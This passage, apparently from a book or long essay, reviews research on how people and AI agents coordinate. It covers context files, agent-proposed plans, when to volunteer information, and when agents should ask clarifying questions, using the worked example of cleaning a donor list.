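Programmers have made the most use of written documents. Many software projects now include a context file, often called AGENTS.md, that describes the project and its conventions. Coding agents load it when they start. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They gave agents 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from 12 less familiar ones whose developers had written context files. The four agents were Codex on GPT-5.2, Codex on GPT-5.1 mini, Claude Code on Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Code on Qwen3-30B-Coder.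 Each agent worked without a context file, with an AI-generated one and, on the 138 tasks, with the developers' own.

Compared with having no file, generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5 percent on the first set of tasks and 2 percent on the second, while developers' files raised it by 2.4 percent. None of these differences was statistically significant, but developers' files did significantly better than generated ones. Generated files increased costs by 20 percent on the first set and 23 percent on the second, and developers' files increased them by up to 19 percent.

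The agents acted on the files' contents. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost. The project overviews did not help agents reach the relevant code any sooner. An agent can explore a project itself, so a summary of what it would find adds little. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend writing down only requirements that the project's other documents leave out, such as unusual conventions.

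Written agreements may still help, despite this study's results. Many of the original requests in the 138 tasks were too vague to test, and some were empty. The researchers therefore had a language model write a detailed description of each task, including the expected behaviour and a specification, using the developers' actual solution. Every agent received this description, with or without a context file. The experiment measured what general background adds to a good briefing and did not compare good briefings with vague ones. It also scored only whether the code passed its tests, so a rule such as "never edit this folder" could do what the developers want without affecting the score.

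The finding on cost may not generalize either. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) mentions another study from the same year that reported that context files made Codex agents more efficient.

A shared specification can also fall out of date as the work changes. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, describe how their own group at Microsoft Research kept its goals, specifications and meeting transcripts in a store that both people and agents could use. Between March and October 2026, the goals and specifications often stayed the same while the group's thinking changed. The newer thinking was mostly in 186 meeting transcripts, but agents consulted the goals and specifications first. An out-of-date specification may be worse than none, because the agent will follow it and people will assume it reflects their latest agreement.

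Writing one can still be worthwhile because it can reveal differences among the people. The same researchers studied a scientific team in which three members gave three different answers to a single question from an agent.

### Plans that the agent proposes

Asking the agent for a plan lets the person see how it has interpreted the request and correct it before it spends an hour on the wrong thing. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a charger for a Surface laptop. The request is clear and a plan to search Amazon is reasonable, but the user may know that only Microsoft's site sells the official charger. People often remember such details only when they see a plan that gets them wrong.

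In Magentic-UI, the agent first asks a question if the request seems unclear. It then lists the steps it plans to take, which the user can edit, ask to change or accept, and it starts work only after the user accepts them. In a study, 12 participants used it for three jobs at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and working out whether a family would save money with annual aquarium passes. Seven edited plans, usually to add personal preferences. Some complained that the plans were wordy, and three found that the system did not take account of their changes.

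The researchers also tested the system on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, with a language model playing the user. The agents ran on GPT-4o and answered 30.3 percent of the questions correctly on their own. With a simulated user who had extra information about each task, they answered 51.9 percent correctly. Not all of the gain came from joint planning, because the simulated user also helped when the agents got stuck and supplied the final answer itself in 18 percent of tasks.

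*Cocoa*, a system for scientific researchers, lets the user and the agent share more of the planning. Its agent writes a plan into the user's own document, and the user can edit each step and assign it to the agent or themselves. They can also change the plan after seeing the results of the early steps. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) had 16 researchers use *Cocoa* on open questions from their own projects and compared it with an ordinary chat window connected to the same GPT-4o agent. Participants found *Cocoa* easier to steer, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 against 3 for chat. Ratings of ease of use and general usefulness did not differ significantly.

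Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps and reassigned 15, so they accepted most of what the agent proposed. They spent about a third of the session reading results, compared with more than half in the chat version. Feng and colleagues measured how people used and rated the system, but not whether the results were better.

The division of labour also changed with experience. In the lab, participants gave nearly every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity. When seven of them used *Cocoa* in their own work for a week, they kept more steps for themselves, such as close reading, running experiments and developing the main idea. One often kept the last step because it contained the project's main innovation and he did not trust the agent with something nobody had done before. People will therefore probably want a different division of labour after a week from the one they agreed on in the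 first session.

Reviewing a plan takes time. *Waypoint* (2026) presents a tool that lets people comment on and edit specific parts of a coding agent's plan before approving it. Over 32 planning sessions, review and revision took an average of 18.0 minutes with the tool and 8.2 minutes with the agent's built-in planning mode, including the time the agent spent on revisions. Even with the extra time, participants reviewed plans selectively.

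### When a plausible plan is wrong

Selective review is risky because a wrong plan can look just as orderly as a right one. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people complete six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip, with an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo. Three of the agent's initial plans were good and three were flawed. Each participant worked under one of four conditions, depending on whether they could edit the plan and whether they could correct the agent's actions as it carried the plan out.

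The researchers counted trust as well placed if a participant trusted a plan with a perfect quality rating or distrusted any other. Between 75 and 97 percent of participants in each condition judged the good plans correctly, compared with between 3 and 27 percent for the flawed plans. Letting participants edit the plan did not significantly improve these judgements on any task. One participant explained that they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

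The clearest case was a request for two currency exchanges. The agent could carry out only one action per step, and its plan put both exchanges in the same step, so it never made the second one. The task failed every time for people who could not edit the plan, yet at least 80 percent of them trusted the plan. Those who could edit it did only slightly better, with success rates of 10 and 13 percent. Participants had learned the one-action rule in a tutorial, but users easily forget this kind of technical limit.

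The figures for another task exaggerate the problem. The plan for paying a credit card bill had a mediocre rating, so anyone who trusted it counted as wrong. But the agent completed that task correctly 78 percent of the time when it worked without human involvement, so trusting the imperfect plan was reasonable.

Editing also made good plans worse. When the agent worked without supervision on the alarm task, it succeeded 95 percent of the time with its own plan and 75 percent of the time with plans that participants had been free to edit. People who could edit plans also reported more mental effort and less confidence. Correcting the agent during the work helped more consistently, although the benefit was significant for only one task. When participants could not edit the plan for a trip to Japan, a task where the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request, supervision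 raised the success rate from 6 to 23 percent.

Even with a top-rated plan, the agent failed on about a third of tasks, mostly because it chose wrong details or could not produce a valid action. Current agents are far more capable than GPT-3.5-turbo and would make fewer such errors. But people may not have become better at spotting a bad plan, and a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to see.

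A list of steps can omit the decision that matters. An agent might propose to open the donor list, remove the duplicates and save a new file. Anyone would approve this plan, because it doesn't specify what counts as a duplicate. The manager would learn more by asking the agent to state the choices it has made and give an example of each, such as two rows it would treat as the same donor and two it would not.

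Petridis and colleagues suggest two other ways to reveal a misunderstanding. The agent can produce a rough draft of part of the result, or test the whole job on a small scale. For a literature review, a test with a few papers might show that the agent can't get into an important library. For the donor list, a test on the first 50 rows would show the manager how the agent matches names, provided those rows include some difficult cases. The researchers haven't tested either idea, but both let people judge actual work, which is usually easier than judging a description.

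### Plays that both partners know

Some jobs recur so often that people shouldn't have to plan them from scratch. In 2007, the human-factors researchers Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed that people direct automated systems as a coach directs a sports team, by calling plays. A play is a named method that both sides already know for reaching a goal, with some details left open. The person can call a play by name and leave the rest to the system, or specify particular steps and limits. This requires a shared model that breaks larger tasks into smaller ones, so that the person can give instructions at whatever level suits the occasion. Miller and Parasuraman built a prototype for planning missions with uncrewed aircraft.

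Magentic-UI has a similar feature called saved plans. When a job is complete, the user can have a language model turn the record of it, including the user's corrections, into a reusable plan. The user can edit this plan, run it again or attach it to a related request. Someone who books the same shuttle to work every week, for instance, has to explain the pick-up point only once. Mozannar and colleagues left this feature out of their user study because the sessions lasted only an hour, so they have no results on how well it works.

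A play combines the speed of a short instruction with the detail of a specification, but it also keeps the assumptions its author made when writing it. If the manager saves "monthly donor clean-up" as a play, it will suit the current list. But if the charity later adds a column for people who have asked not to receive letters, two rows that differ only in that column will no longer match. The play should therefore list the conditions it depends on, such as the columns it expects, and have the agent check them before starting.

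## Telling the partner what it needs without being asked

A briefing covers only what its author knows at the time. Suppose the printing company asks for postcodes in a separate column while the agent is cleaning the donor list. Daniel splits the address column in two, but the agent is still comparing rows by the old columns. Daniel could tell the agent, or the agent could ask whether anything has changed. If neither happens, the manager may find the mistake on Friday.

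### Pushing, pulling and closing the loop

Team members push information when they send it before a partner asks, and pull it when they request it. In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) counted status updates, suggestions and plans for later steps as pushes, and questions about a teammate's status and repeated requests as pulls. The anticipation ratio is the number of pushes divided by the number of pulls. Researchers often treat a high ratio as a sign that team members foresee what the others need.

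Pushing takes one message where pulling takes two, and the partner doesn't have to stop and wait for an answer. It also works for facts that the partner doesn't know to ask about. An agent that assumes the columns are fixed has no reason to ask Daniel about them. But to push well, the sender has to know what the partner is doing, what information that requires, when they need it and whether they already have it. Someone with a poor model of the partner can only send everything or wait for requests. Pulling is easier on the sender because the request shows what is missing. (When an agent should ask about unclear instructions is a separate decision.)

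A message may arrive and still be misunderstood. In closed-loop communication, a strict form of grounding, the receiver restates the message and the sender confirms or corrects it. In *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*, Gervits, Thurston and colleagues built robots that respond to a spoken order with a sentence such as "Robot two here, okay I am moving to area Alpha". If the person meant Beta, they can correct the robot before it leaves, whereas a plain "okay" would show only that it had heard something. The robots needed this check because only about half of the instructions people gave them were both understood and possible to carry out. Today's language models would understand far more of them, but an agent can still misread a clear sentence. If Daniel reports the new column, a useful reply would be "I'll now treat rows as identical only if the street and the postcode both match."

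### When a message is worth sending

Computer scientists have tried to state exactly when a team member should volunteer information. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque developed joint-intention theory around 1990. It holds that when people or machines commit to a goal together, any member who learns that the goal has been reached, has become impossible or no longer matters must make sure the others know, so that they don't keep working for nothing. For example, if Daniel hears that the charity has cancelled the mailing, he must make sure the agent stops. If the agent finds that it can't open the file before Monday, it must tell the manager, even if she hasn't asked.

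The theory doesn't specify how teammates should learn that the goal has been reached. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) describes a simple policy from 1995, in which an agent announces that the goal has been reached as soon as it believes so. This is safe, but the announcement is redundant if everyone saw it happen. *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, which describes Milind Tambe's 1997 system STEAM, points out that the theory requires mutual belief, not necessarily a message.

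STEAM agents therefore weigh the cost of a message against the cost of silence. Let *p* be the chance that the partner lacks a fact, *L* the loss if the partner acts without it, and *c* the cost of the message. Sending the message costs *c* whatever happens, and staying silent costs *p* × *L* on average. The agent should send the message if

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the agent has moved the donor list to a new folder. If Daniel doesn't know, he will waste 20 minutes correcting the old copy. A message takes 2 minutes to write, read and act on. If there is a 30 percent chance that he doesn't know, staying silent wastes an average of 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes, so the message is worth sending. If the chance is only 5 percent, because he was probably watching when the file moved, staying silent wastes an average of 1 minute and the message isn't worth sending. At 10 percent, both options take an average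 of 2 minutes.

STEAM measures a message's burden on the whole team, which matters even more with today's agents. An agent can write a message in a second, so most of the burden falls on the person who has to stop and read it. A designer who counted only the sender's effort would judge almost every message worth sending.

If a message might prevent a large enough loss, it is worth taking two minutes to send it, even when the partner almost certainly knows the information already. Baker, Schaefer and Hill (2019), in *Teamwork and Communication Methods and Metrics for Human–Autonomy Teaming*, recall one such loss, when friendly fire brought down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in 1994, partly because of miscommunication.

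The rule also shows how a better model of the partner saves time, by preventing both unnecessary messages and harmful silence. Suppose the agent has ten facts, and Daniel would lose 20 minutes for each one he didn't know. He lacks three of them, but the agent doesn't know which. There is a 30 percent chance that he lacks any given fact, so the agent should send all ten, which takes 20 minutes. If it knew which three he lacked, it would send only those, which would take 6 minutes. Now suppose there are 20 facts and Daniel lacks one. The chance for each is 5 percent, so the agent should send none, and Daniel loses 20 minutes. If the agent knew which fact he lacked, it could tell him in 2 minutes.

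### A drone crew with a synthetic pilot

Much of the evidence on pushing information between people and machines comes from a single simulation. A crew of three flies a simulated drone and tries to photograph as many ground targets as it can in 40 minutes. The navigator plans the route and knows each target's speed and altitude limits and how close the drone must be for a photo to count. The pilot flies the drone, and the photographer operates the camera. Each has information the others need, and in most of the experiments they communicate by text.

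For every target, the navigator must give the pilot the limits, the pilot and photographer must agree on a speed and altitude that suit the camera, and the photographer must tell the others whether the photo is good. Until the photographer does, the pilot doesn't know whether to fly on or try again.

*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared a computer program with human pilots. Ten crews had a novice human pilot, ten had an expert, and ten had the program, which was based on a model of human cognition. The program could not connect facts that arrived in separate messages, so the researchers told all 30 crews to put everything about a location in one message.

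*How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium* (Bibyk, Blaha and Myers, 2021) compared these crews with all-human crews that had not been given this instruction. In the 30 instructed crews, about 90 percent of the navigators' messages about a location covered every type of limit, even if only to say that none applied. The kind of pilot made little difference. In the uninstructed crews that spoke aloud, the figure was 40 to 50 percent. In those that typed, it rose over the first four missions but never exceeded 90 percent.

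People usually leave out whatever doesn't apply when they share enough common ground for the partner to infer it. With an agent, a complete message is safer, because a missing speed limit could mean either that there is none or that the navigator forgot it. But accommodating one limited partner may restrict a crew's freedom to develop its own routines. Bibyk and colleagues suggest that this freedom may have helped the uninstructed typing crews, who performed better than some of the 30 crews.

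The program also seems to have affected how the people worked with each other. According to Johnson and colleagues, crews with the program came to share less information and adapt less well. Crews with the expert, who sent and requested information before it was needed, came to communicate better. They attribute the program's effect to its limited ability to communicate, not to its being artificial. An agent that never volunteers information may therefore also harm how its human teammates work together.

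### What good crews did when something failed

A later experiment examined pushing and pulling when equipment or the agent failed. Each of its 22 crews had two participants and a pilot, whom the participants believed was an AI but who was an experimenter following a script. Each crew flew ten missions over two seven-hour sessions, with two failures in every mission except the first. In a display failure, someone's screen stopped showing information such as the altitude. In a pilot failure, the pilot repeatedly asked a question that a teammate had already answered, flew on before the photographer was ready, or misunderstood an instruction.

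The researchers classed eight crews as strong, seven as middling and seven as weak, based on their scores and how many failures they overcame. The table shows the average number of pushes and pulls per minute.

| Crews | Type of message | No failure | Display failure | Pilot failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Pushes | 1.18 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Strong | Pulls | 0.81 | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| Middling | Pushes | 1.12 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
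| Middling | Pulls | 0.68 | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| Weak | Pushes | 0.94 | 1.42 | 1.50 |
| Weak | Pulls | 0.85 | 1.35 | 1.39 |

All the crews communicated more when something failed. Strong crews volunteered even more information when the pilot failed than when only a display did, while weak crews responded to both failures in much the same way. The total number of chat messages did not differ significantly between the three groups, so the strong crews were not simply more talkative.

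Strong crews both pushed and pulled more as the failures became more complex, although the researchers had expected them to replace pulling with pushing. The strong crews' anticipation ratio, their average pushes divided by their average pulls, was 1.46 when nothing was wrong and 1.25 during pilot failures. The middling crews had the highest ratio in normal conditions, 1.65. A high ratio is therefore a poor way to identify the best crew, at least when things go wrong. When a partner behaves unexpectedly, nobody can model it well enough to predict what it needs, so asking is sensible.

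These results do not prove that pushing helped the crews overcome the failures. For some pilot failures, the crew had to repeat correct information until the pilot accepted it, and each attempt could count as a push. Weak crews may have pushed less because they had given up, or because they trusted the pilot less. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the role of trust in human-autonomy teaming*, also had a person play the agent in a drone crew, and found that low-performing teams trusted the agent less than other teams did.

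### Training communication or trust

If good crews share more information and trust the agent more, training might improve information sharing or trust. Johnson and colleagues tested both possibilities with 30 crews, split into three groups of ten. Each crew again had two participants and a person playing an AI pilot.

The pilot set an example for the coordination group during one 40-minute practice mission by sending or requesting important information after a delay of 20 seconds, compared with 60 seconds in the other groups. The introductory slides also encouraged these crews to share information. The trust group learned from its slides that the pilot was still in development and would make mistakes, so they would need to be persistent. During its practice, the pilot responded slowly and a researcher prompted participants to resend their messages. The third group received only basic training.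 All the crews then flew five missions, four of which included failures.

Crews with coordination training had a higher anticipation ratio than both other groups. They also photographed targets more efficiently than the basic group and were more likely to overcome pilot failures. They were no better at overcoming display failures, although the researchers had predicted they would be. A display failure often required the crew to send information by an unusual route, such as through the navigator when the photographer could not reach the pilot. In the practice mission, the crews had learned to complete the usual exchange sooner but not to invent a new one.

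Trust training kept crews' trust in the pilot steadier. After the last mission, crews with this training agreed more strongly than the others that they trusted the pilot, although a longer questionnaire showed no significant difference. But they performed no better than the basic group. Only the pilot could fly the drone, so a crew member who recognised a failure could not take over and still had to get the right message to the pilot. Knowing when to distrust an agent should be more useful when the person can take over or check its work.

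These results are tentative because each group had only ten crews. The coordination training combined slides with the pilot's example, so the trial cannot separate their effects. Still, a short practice session affected communication for hours, long after the pilot had returned to its usual delays. This suggests that an agent's first few exchanges with a new partner set a pattern for the rest of the work.

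### Teams with several AI members

*Let's Think Together!* compared three-person human teams with three-member teams that included one or two AIs. The teams worked in NeoCITIES, a simulation in which emergency services must share scarce resources under time pressure. Both kinds of team built shared understanding gradually, and communication sped this up. In the mixed teams, stating goals explicitly and communicating about actions were particularly helpful. People in these teams trusted their AI teammates less and felt that the team had less shared understanding. The similarity of their mental models was also inconsistent.

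People can often guess another person's goal from the situation, but they have less basis for guessing an AI's goal. An AI that states its goal without being asked is therefore more likely than a person to tell them something new.

In *I See You*, another NeoCITIES study, mixed teams outperformed all-human teams, and mixed teams with more than one AI member did best. This does not necessarily mean that they communicated better, since the AI members may simply have been good at allocating resources.

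In a team with several agents, someone also has to keep them informed about each other. Gervits and colleagues tested whether a person would do this. In virtual reality, each participant marked landmarks on a map while two robots repaired damaged tubes on a spacecraft. In one group, the robots shared a store of knowledge. In the other, each robot had its own, and the participant could tell either robot what the other was doing or which tubes the other had repaired.

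The participants rarely did so. Robots without shared knowledge often went to the same area, or to one that the other had just finished. They and their human partners repaired 35 percent of the damaged tubes, against 54 percent in the group with shared knowledge. Participants in that group were also more accurate on the map (81 percent against 63 percent), although they did not report a lower workload. The analysis covered only 26 people, after the researchers excluded ten for technical problems or failure to follow instructions. But the difference was large, and these robots really were autonomous. If two agents work on the donor list, it is better for them to read the same record of changes than for the manager to carry messages between them.

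### When messages made the team worse

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that teams did worse when both partners could send messages. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what someone else believes and intends, and it is mutual when both partners do it. The researchers had 68 people each run a simulated kitchen with an agent based on GPT-4o mini. The partners had to prepare burgers before orders expired, without blocking each other or making the same thing twice. Each could see the whole kitchen and everything the other did.

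The four groups of participants differed in who could send messages: both partners, only the person, only the agent, or neither. People sent messages by clicking one of 11 buttons, such as a request for an ingredient, and the agent wrote short sentences. Everyone played three games with an agent that periodically inferred the person's habits and plans and three with an agent that did not. The table shows the average of participants' best scores. A burger was worth 15 to 25 points.

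| Who could send messages | Agent without inference | Agent with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |

Teams without messaging scored about 15 points more, roughly the value of one burger, than teams with two-way messaging. Two-way teams also averaged 0.77 more failures (missed orders, wrong dishes and fires) per game than teams in which only the person could send messages.

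Most participants sent less than one message per game, so writing messages can't have taken much of their time. Reading may have been the bigger problem, since participants said it was hard to pay attention to the agent's messages while playing, and they mostly watched what it did instead. Some did find the messages useful, because they could avoid a task the agent had said it was already doing. But STEAM's rule would favor sending few messages in a kitchen where everything is visible, because there is usually little chance that the partner is missing information, and looking away from the stove to read interrupts the cooking.

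With human partners, the agent's ability to infer plans made no significant difference to the score, although it had raised the average from 115.5 to 136 in ten test games with a scripted partner. People may already have been adapting to the agent, leaving it less to gain by adapting to them. They felt better understood by the agent that inferred their plans. This could be valuable in longer work, but it is not evidence that the partners coordinated better.

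### Silent, constant and selective messaging

Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From Assumptions to Actions*, gave their agent a rule much like STEAM's. The agent lists what it is assuming about things it can't see, such as whether there is a cupcake in the living room or whether its partner knows where one is. For each combination of assumptions, it considers an action, which may be a movement or a message. It then scores the action:

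score = likelihood × gain − weight × cost.

The likelihood is the chance that the assumptions are true, and the gain is how much the action would help if they are. The cost depends on how far the agent would have to move or how long the message is. The agent takes the action with the highest score, so it sends a message only when that seems better than going to look for itself. The designers of Tambe's system had to supply the probabilities and costs, but here a language model estimates the likelihood and the gain.

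The researchers first tested pairs of agents based on GPT-4o mini in a simulated house, where they had to find objects and bring them to the right place. Each agent could see only its surroundings and had to open cupboards to see what was inside. Selective agents finished in an average of 42.8 steps and sent 1.7 messages. Four earlier systems needed 46.8 to 64.0 steps and sent 6 to 10 messages. The result depended on choosing a suitable weight for costs. When the researchers halved that weight, the selective agents needed 58.7 steps.

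Twelve people then worked with three versions of the agent, also based on GPT-4o mini. Teams took an average of 75.7 steps with the version that never sent messages, 114.3 with the one that sent a message before every physical action, and 72.4 with the one that sent messages selectively.

The constant agent did poorly partly because sending a message uses up a step that it could have spent moving. Few designers would make an agent report before every action, and the experiment is weak evidence about an agent that sends messages moderately often. The gap between silent and selective messaging is only about three steps, which is too small to rely on with 12 participants. The gap was similarly small when two agents worked together, where the version that could not communicate took 45.4 steps.

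The ratings are a stronger reason to prefer selective messages to silence. Participants trusted the selective agent significantly more than the silent one and thought its actions fitted their intentions better. They also rated it more useful and efficient than the constant one. In interviews, some said they couldn't tell what the silent agent was doing, and others said the constant agent kept interrupting them. A few messages may therefore be worthwhile even if they save no time on the current job, because they help the person learn what to expect.

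### Matching the policy to the task

The results of these experiments differ on whether communication helps, but the tasks explain much of the difference. In the drone crew, nobody could do their part without information that only a teammate had, and crews that learned to share it early overcame more pilot failures. The spacecraft robots also held different information, and they did better when they shared it automatically. In the kitchen, both partners could already see everything and had no time to read, and two-way messaging was associated with lower scores and more failures. The house task was in between, and a few well-chosen messages worked at least as well as silence.

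No experiment has tested one messaging policy across all these tasks, and several of the "agents" were not AI systems. People played the pilot in both the 22-crew experiment and the training trial. In *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*, Demir, McNeese and Cooke compared crews told that their pilot was synthetic with crews told that it was a human in another place. Such studies show how people treat a partner they believe is a machine, but not whether a real agent would choose the right information to send unasked. The kitchen and house agents used a language model, but a small one from 2024. Newer models should be better at judging what a partner needs, although people still need time to read their messages.

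Cleaning the donor list is more like flying the drone than running the kitchen, because the manager can't see most of what the agent does and can usually spare a minute to read a message. The agent should tell her straight away if it can't finish by Thursday, if the file has changed in a way that affects the matching, or if it has moved something that she or Daniel is about to use. It should not message her for every thousand rows it checks, since that progress can go on a display she can look at when she wants.

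## Deciding when the agent should ask

Suppose the agent finds a second sheet in the donor file, listing people who gave online. Some donors are on both sheets, and the manager hasn't said whether they should get one letter or two. The agent can ask her or search for the answer, perhaps in last year's mailing list. It can carry on removing identical rows within each sheet, which it has to do anyway. Or it can assume she wants one letter per person and merge the sheets.

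Asking a question takes the manager's attention, while searching for the answer takes the agent's time and may find nothing. Carrying on with other work causes no delay at first, but that work will run out. Making an assumption does no harm if it is right but may do a lot if it is wrong.

### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists judge a question by how much its answer would improve what happens next, which they call the value of information. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define it for an AI assistant in roughly this way:

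value of a question = expected result of the best action after the answer − expected result of the best action now.

Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the manager wants one letter per person, and a wrong guess would take 30 minutes to fix. If the agent doesn't ask, its best action is to merge the sheets, which wastes an average of 0.3 × 30 = 9 minutes. Her answer would save those 9 minutes and take 2 minutes of her time, so the agent should ask. If a wrong guess took only 5 minutes to fix, her answer would save an average of only 1.5 minutes, so the agent should merge the sheets and tell her what it assumed. STEAM agents make the same comparison before they send a message, but here the agent is the one that lacks the information.

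Uncertainty alone is a poor reason for an agent to ask a question. Pranav M R and colleagues imagine a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant doesn't know what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of, and it could ask about either. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table is probably more useful.

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, gave an early statement of this reasoning for software that assists people. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and could open the calendar or draft an appointment. It estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted this help, and then acted, asked or did nothing, whichever had the highest expected value. For acting, the calculation is

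expected value = *p* × value if the user wants it + (1 − *p*) × value if the user doesn't.

Suppose the right choice between acting and doing nothing is worth 1, the wrong choice is worth 0, and a question is worth 0.8 either way because it leads to the right choice but bothers the user. If *p* is the probability that acting is right, acting is worth *p* on average and doing nothing is worth 1 − *p*. LookOut should do nothing if *p* is below 0.2, ask if it is between 0.2 and 0.8, and act if it is above 0.8.

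These thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else and a question is worth only 0.6, LookOut should ask only when *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6. Horvitz also found that people spent more time on longer messages before they wanted help with scheduling, so LookOut waited longer to offer help with those messages.

He also suggested that a system do less when unsure, but do it correctly. If LookOut couldn't determine which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week. The agent could likewise clean each sheet separately and give the manager a list of the people on both. She would still have to make a decision, but she could do it when it suited her.

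All these calculations use the agent's own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. An agent that is certain "duplicates" covers both sheets will calculate that asking is worthless, and will merge them.

### When an answer comes too late

An agent that continues with other work also has to know how long the question can wait. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how an answer loses value as the work proceeds. They used 84 task variants whose instructions lacked a goal (what to produce), an input (which data to use), a constraint (a rule or threshold) or context. The tasks came from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, where agents use software tools; TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace; and SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair code.

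The agents could not ask questions. Instead, the researchers supplied the missing information after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the average number of actions the same model took with full instructions. For comparison, they also ran each task with full instructions and without ever supplying the missing information. In total, they did more than 6,000 runs with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on MCP-Atlas only, DeepSeek V3.2. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

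| When the agent got the information | Goal, MCP-Atlas | Input, MCP-Atlas | Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | Input, SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the instructions | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| After 10% of the work | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
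| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal 10 percent of the way through the task did almost as well as those with full instructions. By 70 percent, learning the goal made no difference. The value of a missing input declined more slowly, and agents still gained a little from receiving it halfway through. Agents that received it at 90 percent did worse than those that never received it, though with only 28 combinations of task and model, this could be chance.

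Gulati and colleagues attribute the decline to the share of work that already depends on the missing fact. If half of the actions so far depended on it, a late answer can recover at most half of its original value. In their example, an agent spends 30 actions on a table for a quarterly report before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. A goal affects nearly every action, whereas an input affects only the steps that use it, and the agent may find the input by itself while exploring.

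The researchers conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first tenth of the work, but their results support this only for MCP-Atlas. In code repair, agents that learned the goal 90 percent of the way through still succeeded far more often than those that never learned it (0.71 against 0.46). This may be partly because some of these repairs took only one action on average with full instructions, so the information arrived at the first action in all five conditions. On TheAgentCompany, agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions, and the timing made no clear difference.

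Asking early still makes sense, because delay also wastes work. On TheAgentCompany, when the missing information came 10 percent of the way through the task, a fully instructed agent would have taken all the same earlier actions. When it came 90 percent of the way through, 22 percent of the earlier actions were ones a fully instructed agent would not have taken. Some of those actions may have been useful exploration, so the true waste is probably lower. For the donor list, the agent should ask about the two sheets before it merges anything, because the answer determines what the finished file contains. It can wait a little longer to ask which list of postcodes to check against.

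### How often agents ask, and about what

In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues let agents ask questions on incomplete tasks from TheAgentCompany. Three models each ran 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 percent of the way through a session, and Claude 50 percent.

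The researchers consider this too late for questions about goals. However, that standard comes mainly from MCP-Atlas, and on the tasks in this test, agents that received the goal early had done no better. Asking more often was not associated with more success either. Claude completed 11 percent of its sessions and GPT-5.2 completed 3 percent, although the two models differ in many other ways.

Newer models have replaced all three, but agents still often fail to ask about missing information. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 tasks in a web browser. Another language model played users of different ages and backgrounds. It answered the agent's questions and phrased each task as the user would, which could leave out requirements. On average, agents met 44 percent of the requirements, compared with 69 percent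 with the original instructions.

The agents could ask up to five questions per task, but asked fewer than one for every four runs. Only 24 percent of their 609 questions were about a requirement that the user had left out. Making agents ask isn't enough, since GPT-6 Astra's results did not recover when Li and colleagues required it to ask a question. In 60 percent of the cases where agents lost points, they had acted on what the user told them and still got a requirement wrong.

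### The cost of asking too much

Users complain about agents that ask too much and about agents that ask too little. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the burden that questions place on the user. They gave each question one point, up to one more if it was hard to read, and up to one more if it was avoidable, for instance because the user had already answered it or the agent could look it up. A language model scored the questions.

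To check these scores, two people compared pairs of conversations. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the raters judged the one with the higher score more tiring 75 percent of the time, excluding ties. Most of this effect came from avoidable questions, such as asking a customer with only one order to confirm which order they mean.

Zhang and colleagues limited the number of questions that eight models could ask in customer-service and shopping tasks. Simulated users withheld some details until an agent asked. Without a limit, agents averaged 49.4 out of 100.

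| Limit on questions | Reduction in attention cost | Points lost | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| Two | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| Three | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

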